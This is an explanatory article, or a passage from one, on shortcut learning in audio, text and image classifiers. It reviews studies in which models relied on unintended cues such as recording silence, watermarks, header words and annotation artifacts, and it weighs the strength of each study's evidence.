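The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. In the recordings, patients and healthy volunteers describe the same picture to an interviewer, who sometimes speaks. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, on these recordings.

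They trained one classifier on full recordings and another on only the silent parts, joined into one piece. Joining them hid the length of each pause, which could be a genuine sign of dementia. For comparison, they used Mandarin recordings from a Shanghai hospital and two competition datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had taken recordings from the Pitt corpus, reduced the noise and evened out the volume. The table gives accuracy in percent.

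| Recordings | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| Pitt corpus, cleaned by Liu and colleagues | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| Mandarin | 81.0 | 57.3 |

Classifiers could label almost every original Pitt recording correctly from silence alone. Cleaning the recordings removed most of this advantage, which suggests that the classifiers had relied on background noise or volume. The same cleaning barely changed accuracy on full Mandarin recordings (from 81.0% to 80.7%), so it probably did not damage the useful parts of the speech.

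The silence test shows that the cue was available, but not that a classifier trained on speech would use it. Liu and colleagues found better evidence of that by training a network only on the participants' speech and testing it only on the interviewers' speech. The network still identified which participants had Alzheimer's disease with 83.1% accuracy, so it had probably learned something present in both speakers' audio, such as the background noise. Interviewers may also speak differently to patients, which could explain why the same test on the Mandarin recordings gave 64.1%.

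### How patients' recordings come to differ

Researchers often record patients and healthy volunteers in different rooms or with different equipment, according to *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024). This does no harm if they study only the transcripts, which contain no room noise, but it becomes a problem when someone later uses the recordings to train a classifier on sound.

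This happened with the Pitt corpus, which dates from the 1980s. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2024) examined ADReSSo and 39 Spanish recordings from a memory clinic in Chile. The Spanish recordings differed in sampling rate (the number of measurements per second) and codec (the method used to store the sound).

| Sampling rate and codec | Patients | Healthy volunteers |
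|---|---|---|
| 11,025 Hz, uncompressed | 16 | 2 |
| 44,100 Hz, compressed (AAC) | 0 | 10 |
| 44,100 Hz, uncompressed | 0 | 1 |
| 48,000 Hz, uncompressed | 5 | 5 |

A rule that labelled every 11,025 Hz recording as a patient's and every other recording as a healthy volunteer's would be right for 32 of the 39. The researchers converted all the recordings to the lowest rate to remove this difference, but classifiers that received only the parts without speech still reached an average AUC of 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Converting the files could not remove other traces of the recording devices. The result was similar when people, rather than software, marked where the speech was, so stray words in the "silent" parts are an unlikely explanation.

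On ADReSSo, the highest average AUC without speech was 66%. Gauder and colleagues attribute this partly to MP3 compression, because one of the two bit-rate modes occurred only in recordings of healthy volunteers. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which mode it was. By one of its counts, 16 of the 77 healthy volunteers had the unusual mode. A classifier that recognised only those 16 files would have an AUC of about 60%, so the mode could explain much, but not all, of the result.

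The proposed mechanism also has a problem. The researchers could reliably identify the bit-rate mode from noise between 14,000 and 16,000 Hz, but they had converted the recordings to 16,000 measurements per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. The classifier could have used the mode only if the mode also left traces below 8,000 Hz.

These cues come from both dataset composition and data representation. The researchers recorded the two groups under different conditions, and later developers gave their classifiers the sound instead of a transcript.

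### Silence in recordings of other illnesses

In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) found the same problem in research on dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speech. In both databases, the patients' recordings were noisier than those of people without the disorder. The average gap in UA-Speech was 11.3 decibels, so the ratio of speech to noise was about 13 times lower for patients.

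Researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on speech and, separately, on the gaps between speech. On the UA-Speech dataset, all seven were more accurate with the gaps. On TORGO, six were more accurate with the gaps, including one that rose from 71.1% to 100%. The seventh scored 60.0% with speech and 57.8% with the gaps. TORGO has only about 15 speakers, so misclassifying one speaker lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

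In September 2026, Jouaiti and Ma published a broader test on five collections of clinical speech. They trained the same type of classifier on full recordings, on the first second, and on the parts without speech, then repeated each test after reducing the noise. They also tried three ways of turning the sound into numbers. The table shows their results with wav2vec 2.0 features, as F1 scores in percent, averaged across classes and weighted by class size.

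| Collection and task | Full recording | First second | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria | 87 | 75 | 90 | 71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 74 | 74 | 74 | 69 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 85 | 71 | 89 | 66 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 75 | 72 | 65 | 62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 74 | 54 | 46 | 54 |

Everyone in the UCLASS collection stutters, so the UCLASS result is about the recording site, not an illness. It shows that the silence in a recording can be used to identify where it was made. The silence would become a cue for illness if one site had more patients than another.

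Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often did as well as full recordings across all the datasets, but the evidence varies widely and is strongest for TORGO, where Schu and colleagues had already found the problem. In MDVR-KCL, silence from the original recordings did much worse than full recordings with all three kinds of features. In DAIC-WOZ, about 24% of participants had depression, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 66%. The full recordings scored only 66% to 75%, so their results were easy to match.

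The first second contained no detected speech in 85% of TORGO recordings but in only 10% of NeuroVoz recordings, so the NeuroVoz result for that second could come largely from speech. The test sets were also small. The researchers held out about a fifth of the speakers, which is about three in TORGO and seven in MDVR-KCL.

To look for the cue in TORGO, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its input features. The most important features measured loudness, which depends on both the speaker and the distance to the microphone. But after they gave all the recordings the same average loudness, the classifier still scored 92% on silence. Loudness was therefore not the only cue, and the study did not identify the others.

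Silence may also contain signs of illness, such as laboured breathing. NeuroVoz reportedly used the same room conditions and equipment for everyone, yet classifiers still scored 65% to 71% on its silent parts before noise reduction. The conditions may have differed in some way nobody recorded, or some of the information may have come from the patients.

Combining collections gives classifiers another cue, the source of each example, as it did when researchers pooled X-rays from several hospitals. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) found that classifiers could easily recognise which of five depression collections a recording came from. Different rates of depression in the collections could therefore raise the pooled AUC, because the source of a recording would help predict whether the speaker was depressed.

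### Adding noise to recordings that contain speech

Tests on silence do not show how much a classifier relies on background sound when speech is available. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Decodability*. They trained classifiers on the unaltered ADReSSo recordings, then added noise and echoes to the recordings and counted how many predictions changed between "healthy" and "Alzheimer's disease".

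Noise changed up to 51% of the predictions for full recordings, while echoes changed at most 8%. The 51% comes from a classifier that used the first layer of a pretrained network, but the most accurate classifiers used the twelfth layer. Noise also changed predictions for recordings that contained only the participant's speech.

This is strong evidence that the output depends on noise, but it doesn't show that the classifier had learned noise as a cue for the disease. The measured noise levels did not differ significantly between patients and healthy volunteers. The strongest added noise was also as loud as the speech, so some predictions may have changed simply because few training recordings were that noisy. Kopar and colleagues conclude only that a classifier can be sensitive to noise even when noise does not distinguish the groups.

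### Coughs planted in happy speech

In clinical recordings, nobody knows exactly which sounds a classifier uses. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, therefore planted a cue themselves. They trained a network to classify each utterance in IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech, as happy, angry, sad or neutral. They then added a cough at a random point in every happy utterance and trained the network again.

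The AUC for happy utterances against all the others rose from 76.1% to 94.3% because the coughs made the task easier, not because the network had become better at recognising happiness. The cause was dataset composition, since only one class contained coughs.

The researchers then checked whether an explanation method could find the coughs. The method produces a relevance map over time instead of over an image:

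1. It divides the recording into segments a tenth of a second long.
2. It makes about 3,000 copies of the recording and silences a different random selection of segments in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.
4. It trains a second, simpler program to predict the score from the list of silenced segments.
5. It measures how much that program relies on each segment.

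For example, suppose the "happy" score is 3 for the original recording, about −1 for copies without the cough, and near 3 for the other copies. The second program will then rely mainly on the segments that contain the cough.

On average, a random segment with a cough ranked above a random segment without one 92% of the time. In an example utterance, the network trained with planted coughs relied most on the cough, while the network trained on the original recordings relied most on the word "great". The second network also relied somewhat on the cough, so a highlighted cough does not by itself prove that a network has learned to associate coughs with happiness.

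A map of relevance over time can pick out a cough because a cough lasts only a moment. The hum of a recording room is present in every segment, so silencing a few segments would leave the hum in the rest. The map could easily fail to show it, just as a relevance map of an image can fail to show blur or compression.

### Sounds that occur together naturally

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, applied the idea to sounds that occur together in ordinary recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each of five pairs, they trained a network on recordings in which the target sound always came with the other sound, then tested it on recordings with and without the other sound. The score is the average of the shares of target and non-target recordings that the network classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

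| Target and accompanying sound | With accompanying sound (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Dog and clock | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Bird and wind | 88.9 | 71.3 |
| Car and male speech | 89.7 | 76.7 |
| Liquid and female speech | 84.7 | 57.9 |

The drop was statistically significant for every pair except the dog and the clock, so a classifier doesn't always use an available cue. The two tests used different recordings of the target sound, and some could have been easier to classify for reasons other than the cue. This probably affected the bird result, because a network trained on birds without wind also did better on the windy recordings (84.5% against 76.2%), even though it could not have learned wind as a cue.

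To find the cues, the researchers kept the most important tenth of each recording and asked six audio-language models to describe it. A language model then looked for descriptions that recurred within a class, and they kept those on which at least three of the six models agreed. The cues found this way included laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds, the method produced only "continuous sound", so someone would have had to listen to the recordings to identify the wind.

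### A music classifier that used sound nobody can hear

Unintended cues in music can lie outside the range of human hearing. GTZAN is a benchmark of 1,000 thirty-second music clips in ten genres. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (2013) described a set of audio features that reduced the error rate on GTZAN to 8.6%, compared with 18.0% for a standard set and 9.4% for the best other method.

*Analysing Scattering-based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) investigated why these features worked so well. The software passes each clip through 85 filters, each responding to a narrow range of frequencies. Twelve of them are centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing, so the classifier received measurements of sound that no listener could use to recognise a genre.

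The software also takes the logarithm of each measurement, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the feature about as much as a rise from 1 to 10. Very faint sounds can therefore affect the classifier as much as loud ones if they differ between genres.

The researchers tested the classifiers in three ways. First, they removed 70 repeated or distorted recordings and made sure no artist appeared in both the training and test sets. The classifiers did worse, so repetition had probably raised the original scores. Second, they replaced the original learning method with a decision tree, which shows more clearly which features matter, and trained it on different groups of features. Third, they weakened the sound below 20 Hz in the test recordings, and the classifiers gave fewer correct answers.

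The third test is an intervention test on the suspected cue. It is convincing because a listener should notice little or no difference in the music. It does not show where the inaudible sound came from. The sound may have come from recording equipment, but some of it could have come from the instruments. In either case, the classifier could use the cue because the genres' recordings differed in it, which is a matter of the dataset's composition, and because the features included it, which is a matter of representation. Filters that started at 20 Hz would have excluded most of the inaudible sound.

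### Header words in newsgroup posts

Text documents often contain words that are not part of the message. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, examined a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. The classifier classified 94% of the test posts correctly.

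Their explanation method, LIME, removes random words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's score. The method used to locate the coughs adapts the same idea. For one post about atheism, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

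The cue was partly a result of how the data was represented, because the developers could have removed the headers before training. Removing them would not have been enough, because Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier also used the names of people who posted often. These names predict the topic because of who wrote the messages in the collection.

Classifiers can also use a text's topic as an unintended cue. Liu and colleagues cite work by Borah and others on classifiers that tell translated texts from texts originally written in the same language. These classifiers relied partly on topic instead of signs of translation.

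### Answering from one sentence of a pair

In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to answer reliably.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier could often identify how two sentences were related without seeing the first one, the premise. It was right for about 67% of the pairs in one large dataset, SNLI, and 53% in another, MultiNLI. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

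The cause was the way people had written the sentences. The datasets' makers gave paid workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each answer. For the premise "A woman is playing a guitar on a stage", a worker might write the following:

- **Implied:** "A person is making music."
- **Contradicted:** "Nobody is playing an instrument."
- **Neither:** "A woman is playing her sister's favourite song."

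Workers can quickly write a contradiction by using a negative word such as "nobody", and safely write an implied sentence by using a general word such as "person". Adding a detail gives them a sentence that may or may not be true. A classifier can learn these patterns without comparing the two sentences. The problem comes from the dataset's composition alone, since the text accurately records what the workers wrote.

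Testing a classifier on the hypothesis alone, like testing one on silence, does not show what a classifier does when it receives the full input. Gururangan and colleagues therefore also tested existing classifiers on full pairs. These classifiers did considerably worse on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, which suggests that they used the same cues, although those pairs may also have been harder.

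The test also misses cues that involve both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that classifiers trained on MultiNLI tended to answer "implied" when the hypothesis repeated words from the premise. Such a classifier might label "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" as implying "The judge thanked the lawyer", a mistake that can't be detected from the hypothesis alone.

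More recent work tries to find such patterns without someone guessing them first. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks for recurring patterns that the task does not require. For each pattern, the model also writes a short test that a program can run on every example, such as whether a text contains "nobody". A second language model later edits texts to help check whether the classifier relies on the pattern. This approach suits header words and negations, but a short test would probably capture a cue as broad as a text's topic less well.

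## Do large pretrained models still rely on unintended cues?

Many of the cues described so far came from fairly small datasets, and larger, more varied training data can remove those that are peculiar to one source. The copyright tag, for example, came from a single website. In a collection with horse photographs from thousands of websites, it would appear on very few horses, so a classifier would gain almost nothing by learning it. A larger collection does not remove a cue that occurs all over the web, because it also contains more examples of that cue.

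### A watermark on cardboard boxes

ImageNet has over a million labelled training photographs, and many of those in the class "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Anders and others used SpRAy and found that a VGG16 network recognised cartons partly by these characters. They tested the pretrained version available through the software library PyTorch, so models built on it could inherit the cue. Several other ImageNet classes have similar watermarks.

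In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) measured how much models rely on the watermark to recognize cartons. The watermark's characters name carton factories or their contact persons, and the researchers suspect that cartons and watermarks are linked across the web.

Unlike the copyright tag, this cue did not raise the benchmark score, because none of the cartons in ImageNet's validation photographs has the watermark. ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of the validation photographs overall.

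The researchers then put a translucent watermark at the centre of every validation photograph. It repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, so it looked like the original watermarks but had different wording. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose to 88%, while its accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

The overall fall in accuracy probably exaggerates the effect of the carton cue. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so some of the fall probably had other causes, such as the watermark hiding part of the object. The rise in accuracy on carton images is better evidence of the cue, because a watermark that only degraded the image would have made cartons harder to recognise too.

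Li and colleagues repeated the test on 19 models, some trained on billions of images. They included OpenAI's CLIP, which learned by matching images from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without training on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the phrase that fits it best, such as "a photo of a carton". Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the watermark was added.

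| Model | Pretraining images | All classes | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | ImageNet only | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo v3) | ImageNet only | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-L/16, trained with labels | ImageNet only | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained without labels (MAE) | ImageNet only | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-H/14 (SWAG), all layers fine-tuned | 3.6 billion from Instagram | −3.1 | +18 |
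| ViT-H/14 (SWAG), only a new last layer trained | 3.6 billion from Instagram | −4.9 | +8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | OpenAI's web collection | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, zero-shot | 2 billion from LAION | −3.6 | +16 |

(ViT stands for vision transformer, a design that divides an image into square patches. The letters B, L and H after it stand for increasing sizes.)

Larger networks lost less accuracy overall, even when trained only on ImageNet, but the watermark still made them much better at finding cartons. Extra data reduced this gain, which across all 19 models was 22 to 52 points for those trained only on ImageNet and 8 to 24 points for those trained on additional data.

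The remaining effect on CLIP is small. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a gain of 12 points amounts to six photographs of cartons. Across all classes, the watermark raised CLIP's average probability of "carton" by no more than 0.03 percentage points. The watermark could help CLIP recognize an ambiguous carton, but it hardly ever caused CLIP to classify another object as one.

Li and colleagues also examined versions of LAION, a public collection of up to 2 billion images, and found watermarked cartons there. This explains how a CLIP model could have learned the cue without training on ImageNet and supports their suspicion that the cue is common on the web.

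Fine-tuning on ImageNet may also have strengthened the cue. The researchers tested SWAG at three sizes, and at each size the gain on cartons was larger after fine-tuning all the layers on ImageNet than after training only a new last layer (24 points against 18, 20 against 6, and 18 against 8). A network that can change all its layers has more opportunity to learn from the watermarked cartons. The differences amount to three to seven photographs, so they are suggestive at most.

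ImageNet was also used to pretrain the deep network that ignored the copyright tag in the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues. Pretraining may have helped that network recognise horses, but a network trained on ImageNet could also learn to recognise cartons by their watermarks.

### Less reliance on one cue and more on another

Li and colleagues also tested whether extra data reduced reliance on backgrounds and surface texture. For backgrounds, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto scenes from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto scenes from random classes. For texture, they used photographs repainted in artistic styles, which keep an object's shape but change its surface. Another test used drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The table gives the results for large vision transformers. Every column except the carton column shows the accuracy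 lost, in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on cartons | Changed background | Changed texture | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 34 | 6.5 | 61.4 | 53.2 |
| SWAG, new last layer | 6 | 7.3 | 60.3 | 10.2 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned | 20 | 2.9 | 63.5 | 12.3 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 12 | 3.7 | 61.3 | 6.3 |
| CLIP, LAION | 12 | 4.5 | 56.9 | 8.4 |

SWAG with a new last layer depended far less on the watermark than the network trained only on ImageNet, but slightly more on the background. In a smaller version of SWAG, the loss from a changed background nearly doubled, from 5.4 to 10.4 points. Li and colleagues compare this trade-off to the game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

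CLIP is an exception, since both versions did better than the ImageNet network on every test in the table. But their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was lower to begin with (76.6% and 72.8%, against 79.7%), so the largest possible drop was slightly smaller.

Scores improved most on artistic renditions, possibly because web collections contain many drawings and sculptures. Repainted photographs remained almost as difficult as before. More varied data seems to help most with the kinds of variation it contains. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

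### How a cue can enter a model before anyone chooses a task

CLIP, SimCLR and many other image models learn without class labels. Training produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. Other developers can then train a small classifier on these numbers for their own task, often without changing the encoder.

A classifier built on a pretrained encoder can use only what the encoder's representation contains. If the encoder records lettering strongly and the shapes of vehicles weakly, lettering will be easier to use in any later task where it happens to predict a class. This can happen even if the encoder's developers did not have that task, or any task, in mind. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, warns that such a flaw can pass to every specialised model built on the encoder.

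In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of two images an encoder treats as similar. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, but the figures here come from the preprint.

An ordinary relevance map explains a class score, but an encoder does not produce one. The researchers therefore explained the similarity between two images, which they calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in their representations and adding the products. Suppose the first number records lettering and the second records wheels. If one truck has the representation (4, 1) and another has (3, 2), their similarity is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, of which 12 comes from lettering.

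Their method, BiLRP, traces each product back to pairs of places in the two images. It makes an LRP map for every number in each representation and multiplies the relevance of each place *i* in the first image by that of each place *j* in the second:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \text{LRP}_i(\Phi_k(x)) \cdot \text{LRP}_j(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here Φ*ₖ*(*x*) is the *k*th number in the representation of image *x*. If the first truck's 4 consists of 3 from a logo and 1 from a number plate, and the second truck's 3 comes entirely from a logo, the two logos together contribute 9 to the similarity, and the first truck's plate and the second truck's logo together contribute 3.

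### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, each a version of ResNet-50. CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar largely because both had a logo in the lower left corner, while the other two encoders relied on the trucks themselves. For photographs of people with fish, all three encoders responded to the people, and CLIP responded mainly to their faces.

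The researchers attribute these differences to how the encoders were trained. Lettering and faces help CLIP match an image with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins instead learn to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same photograph. A person in the centre is likely to appear in both crops, so recording the person is enough to match the crops.

To measure the consequences, the researchers trained linear classifiers on each encoder to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then retested the truck classifiers with the logo added to every photograph. For fish, they kept only photographs that contained people and rebalanced the classes. After these changes, the cue no longer predicted the class. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes a ResNet-50 trained on labels for comparison.

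| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP lost 4.5 points because of the logo, which hardly affected the other models. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points on fish, but the network trained with labels also lost 2, so photographs with people were probably somewhat harder in general.

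The losses are too small to support the researchers' description of all three encoders as "unresponsive to fish features". A classifier using Barlow Twins' representation still identified 75.6% of the fish when every photograph contained a person, so the representation must have held a good deal of information about fish. BiLRP explains why two images are similar, but a classifier can give large weights to features that contribute little to that similarity.

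The same encoder could also do well on one task and badly on the other. Barlow Twins was unaffected by the logo but most affected by the people, while CLIP lost more accuracy to the logo. A cue in a representation therefore affects a task only when it correlates with that task's labels. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) similarly reports that the effect of camera and image-processing traces depends on how strongly they correlate with the labels.

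Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that cues in models trained without labels come more from the training method than from the data. The comparison of encoders partly supports this, but CLIP also learned from different data, images with captions. The labelled photographs matter too. CLIP's training made lettering prominent, but the truck classifier could use a logo as evidence for garbage trucks only because the two were correlated in ImageNet's photographs.

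### An encoder for X-rays

The same researchers studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and captions. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its representations, using chest X-rays from the NIH and from a public collection on GitHub.

The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 14% of the uninfected patients overall, but in 40% of those from the GitHub collection. It classified all the NIH cases correctly. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated infected patients' X-rays as similar because of the lettering printed on them.

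The test set contained only 25 uninfected patients from GitHub, so the 40% represents ten false alarms. These are also hard to attribute to PubMedCLIP. All 2,552 NIH X-rays in the training set were negative, while 272 of the 440 from GitHub were positive. Using the source as a cue would have helped any classifier fit this training data, as in the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues criticised. The published comparison does not include a classifier without a pretrained encoder for this task, so it does not show how much the encoder added to the problem.

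### Defects hidden by better resizing

Factories find faulty products with anomaly detectors, which learn only from images of good ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that such detectors can rely on the wrong features, and attributed this mainly to the detectors' structure. It compares them to the horse Hans, who could not have learned arithmetic from any number of examples, even with no trainer present.

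Kauffmann and colleagues found that their detector, D2Neighbors, wrongly relied on fine pixel noise. It scores a product by summing the squared differences at each pixel between that product and similar good products. Suppose a scratch changes one pixel by 10 and noise changes 50 others by 1. The scratch adds 100 and the noise adds 50, so the product scores 150, while a good product with the same noise scores 50. A factory could then reject products that score above 120. If a smoother way of resizing the images later cuts the noise from 1 to 0.2, the scratched product scores only 102 and passes inspection.

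Something similar happened with real products. The researchers selected five product categories on which the detector did well, then replaced a crude resizing method with one that smooths the image. Although this improved the images, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell from 92% to 80%.

The size of the fall depended on how the detector measures distance. With unsquared differences, the scratch in the example contributes 10 and the noise 50. With fourth powers, the scratch contributes 10,000 and the noise still 50. The real F1 score fell by 19 points with unsquared differences, 12 with squares and 8 with fourth powers. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on a pretrained network, lost 7 points.

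### Does a larger model rely less on cues?

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran the broadest recent test of scale in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public image-text models, without further training, on two sets of images with known cues. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

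In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and the cue is gender, because few of the blonde people are men. Each picture in UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues made, shows a city car or a country car pasted onto a background with another object beside it, and both the background and the object are cues. For example, a pickup truck might stand on a forest road next to a cow, or in an alley next to a fire hydrant.

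Li and colleagues had shown why two misleading cues cause more errors than one. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of cars in which the background and another object each matched the car 95% of the time, and it scored 97.6% on similar pictures. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. When only one cue was misleading, the network could usually still get the right answer from the other.

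Sarridis and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on the group of images it classified worst, such as blonde men or pickups in city scenes. They used rank correlation to compare these scores with model size and other properties. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the models by a property gives the same order as ranking them by score, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
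|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA, but size was unrelated to the score on UrbanCars. A good ImageNet score did not guarantee a good UrbanCars score either. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group scores of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

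Larger models also tend to have more training data, so the researchers made 26 comparisons in which only model size varied. Increasing the size raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, it raised the worst-group score in 12 and lowered it in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. The even split suggests that size had no consistent effect and that a few large losses pulled the average down, although the researchers say that scaling reduced robustness.

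Worst-group accuracy is also an indirect measure of reliance on a cue. If a model recognises 90% of pickups in country scenes but only 40% in city scenes, its worst-group accuracy is 40% because it relies on the surroundings. A model that ignored the surroundings but mistook 60% of all pickups for city cars would have the same score. Comparing accuracy across all the groups would distinguish the two models.

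Training data quality seemed to matter more than model size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, which keeps only well-matched images and captions, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on a similar number of unfiltered pairs averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the averages cover different models, and DFNDR-2B was also enriched after filtering. In better-matched comparisons, larger and curated collections still tended to give better results.

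Smaller patches helped too. When only the patch size varied, increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the worst-group score on UrbanCars by 6.8 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP models with smaller patches made fewer errors caused by the background, but that such errors remained common in large models.

### Captions can help or harm

Learning from captions may make an encoder more sensitive to text in images. In the truck experiment, the logo lowered accuracy with CLIP but hardly changed it with SimCLR or Barlow Twins, which learn from images alone.

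However, learning from images alone does not always protect a model. MoCo v3 also learned this way, and the carton watermark affected it slightly more than it affected the ResNet-50 trained with labels. MoCo v3's last layer had learned from ImageNet's labelled cartons, many of which had the watermark.

Captions can also reduce reliance on a cue. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), researchers assigned a different symbol to each of five chest X-ray labels. During training, 81% of the images carried the symbols for their correct labels, 9% carried symbols for the wrong ones, and 10% carried none. For testing, they put a label's symbol on all the positive X-rays in one set and on all the negative ones in another. Models pretrained on images and text relied less on the symbols. The text may have drawn attention to the disease, whereas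 lettering in a web photograph often repeats the caption.

*From What to How* (2025) traced predictions back to components inside several versions of CLIP and found that text in images remained a source of errors. It also found that red backgrounds influenced melanoma detection in a medical application. The method flags components whose influence does not fit the expected meaning of the class, but it uses another CLIP model to check this, and that model may also rely on unintended cues.

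### Models that answer questions about images

Current assistants can answer open questions about a picture, which makes them harder to test than a classifier with a fixed list of classes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified and validated 124 misleading patterns, then tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about real images that covered these patterns. Even the best models of the time often relied on them.

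That study appeared in June 2025, so it did not test any assistants released since then. The 194 models in the 2026 study are encoders that anyone can download, and some commercial assistants are far larger and have had much more training. The 2026 results are a reason to test newer assistants for unintended cues, but they don't show how often those assistants use them.

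## Does removing the cue repair the classifier?

If a dataset caused a classifier to rely on an unintended cue, changing the dataset should end that reliance, so a repair also tests the diagnosis. Two of the earlier diagnoses passed such a test. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks did better in Indiana when both training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, and Grommelt and colleagues' detectors became more accurate when real and generated training images had the same compression.

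Both teams had enough images to build new training sets. Many developers have only a small dataset with few images that break the pattern, and their classifier has already learned that pattern.

### How 95% accuracy can hide 50%

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a classifier has been repaired, because most test images usually follow the same pattern as the training images. If the seed merchant photographs most of the clover on blue trays and the rest on grey, and does the reverse for vetch, a classifier that relies only on tray colour will still label most of the images correctly.

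| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clover on blue | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Clover on grey | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Vetch on grey | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Vetch on blue | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 50%. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, here 75%, and weights each group equally, regardless of size.

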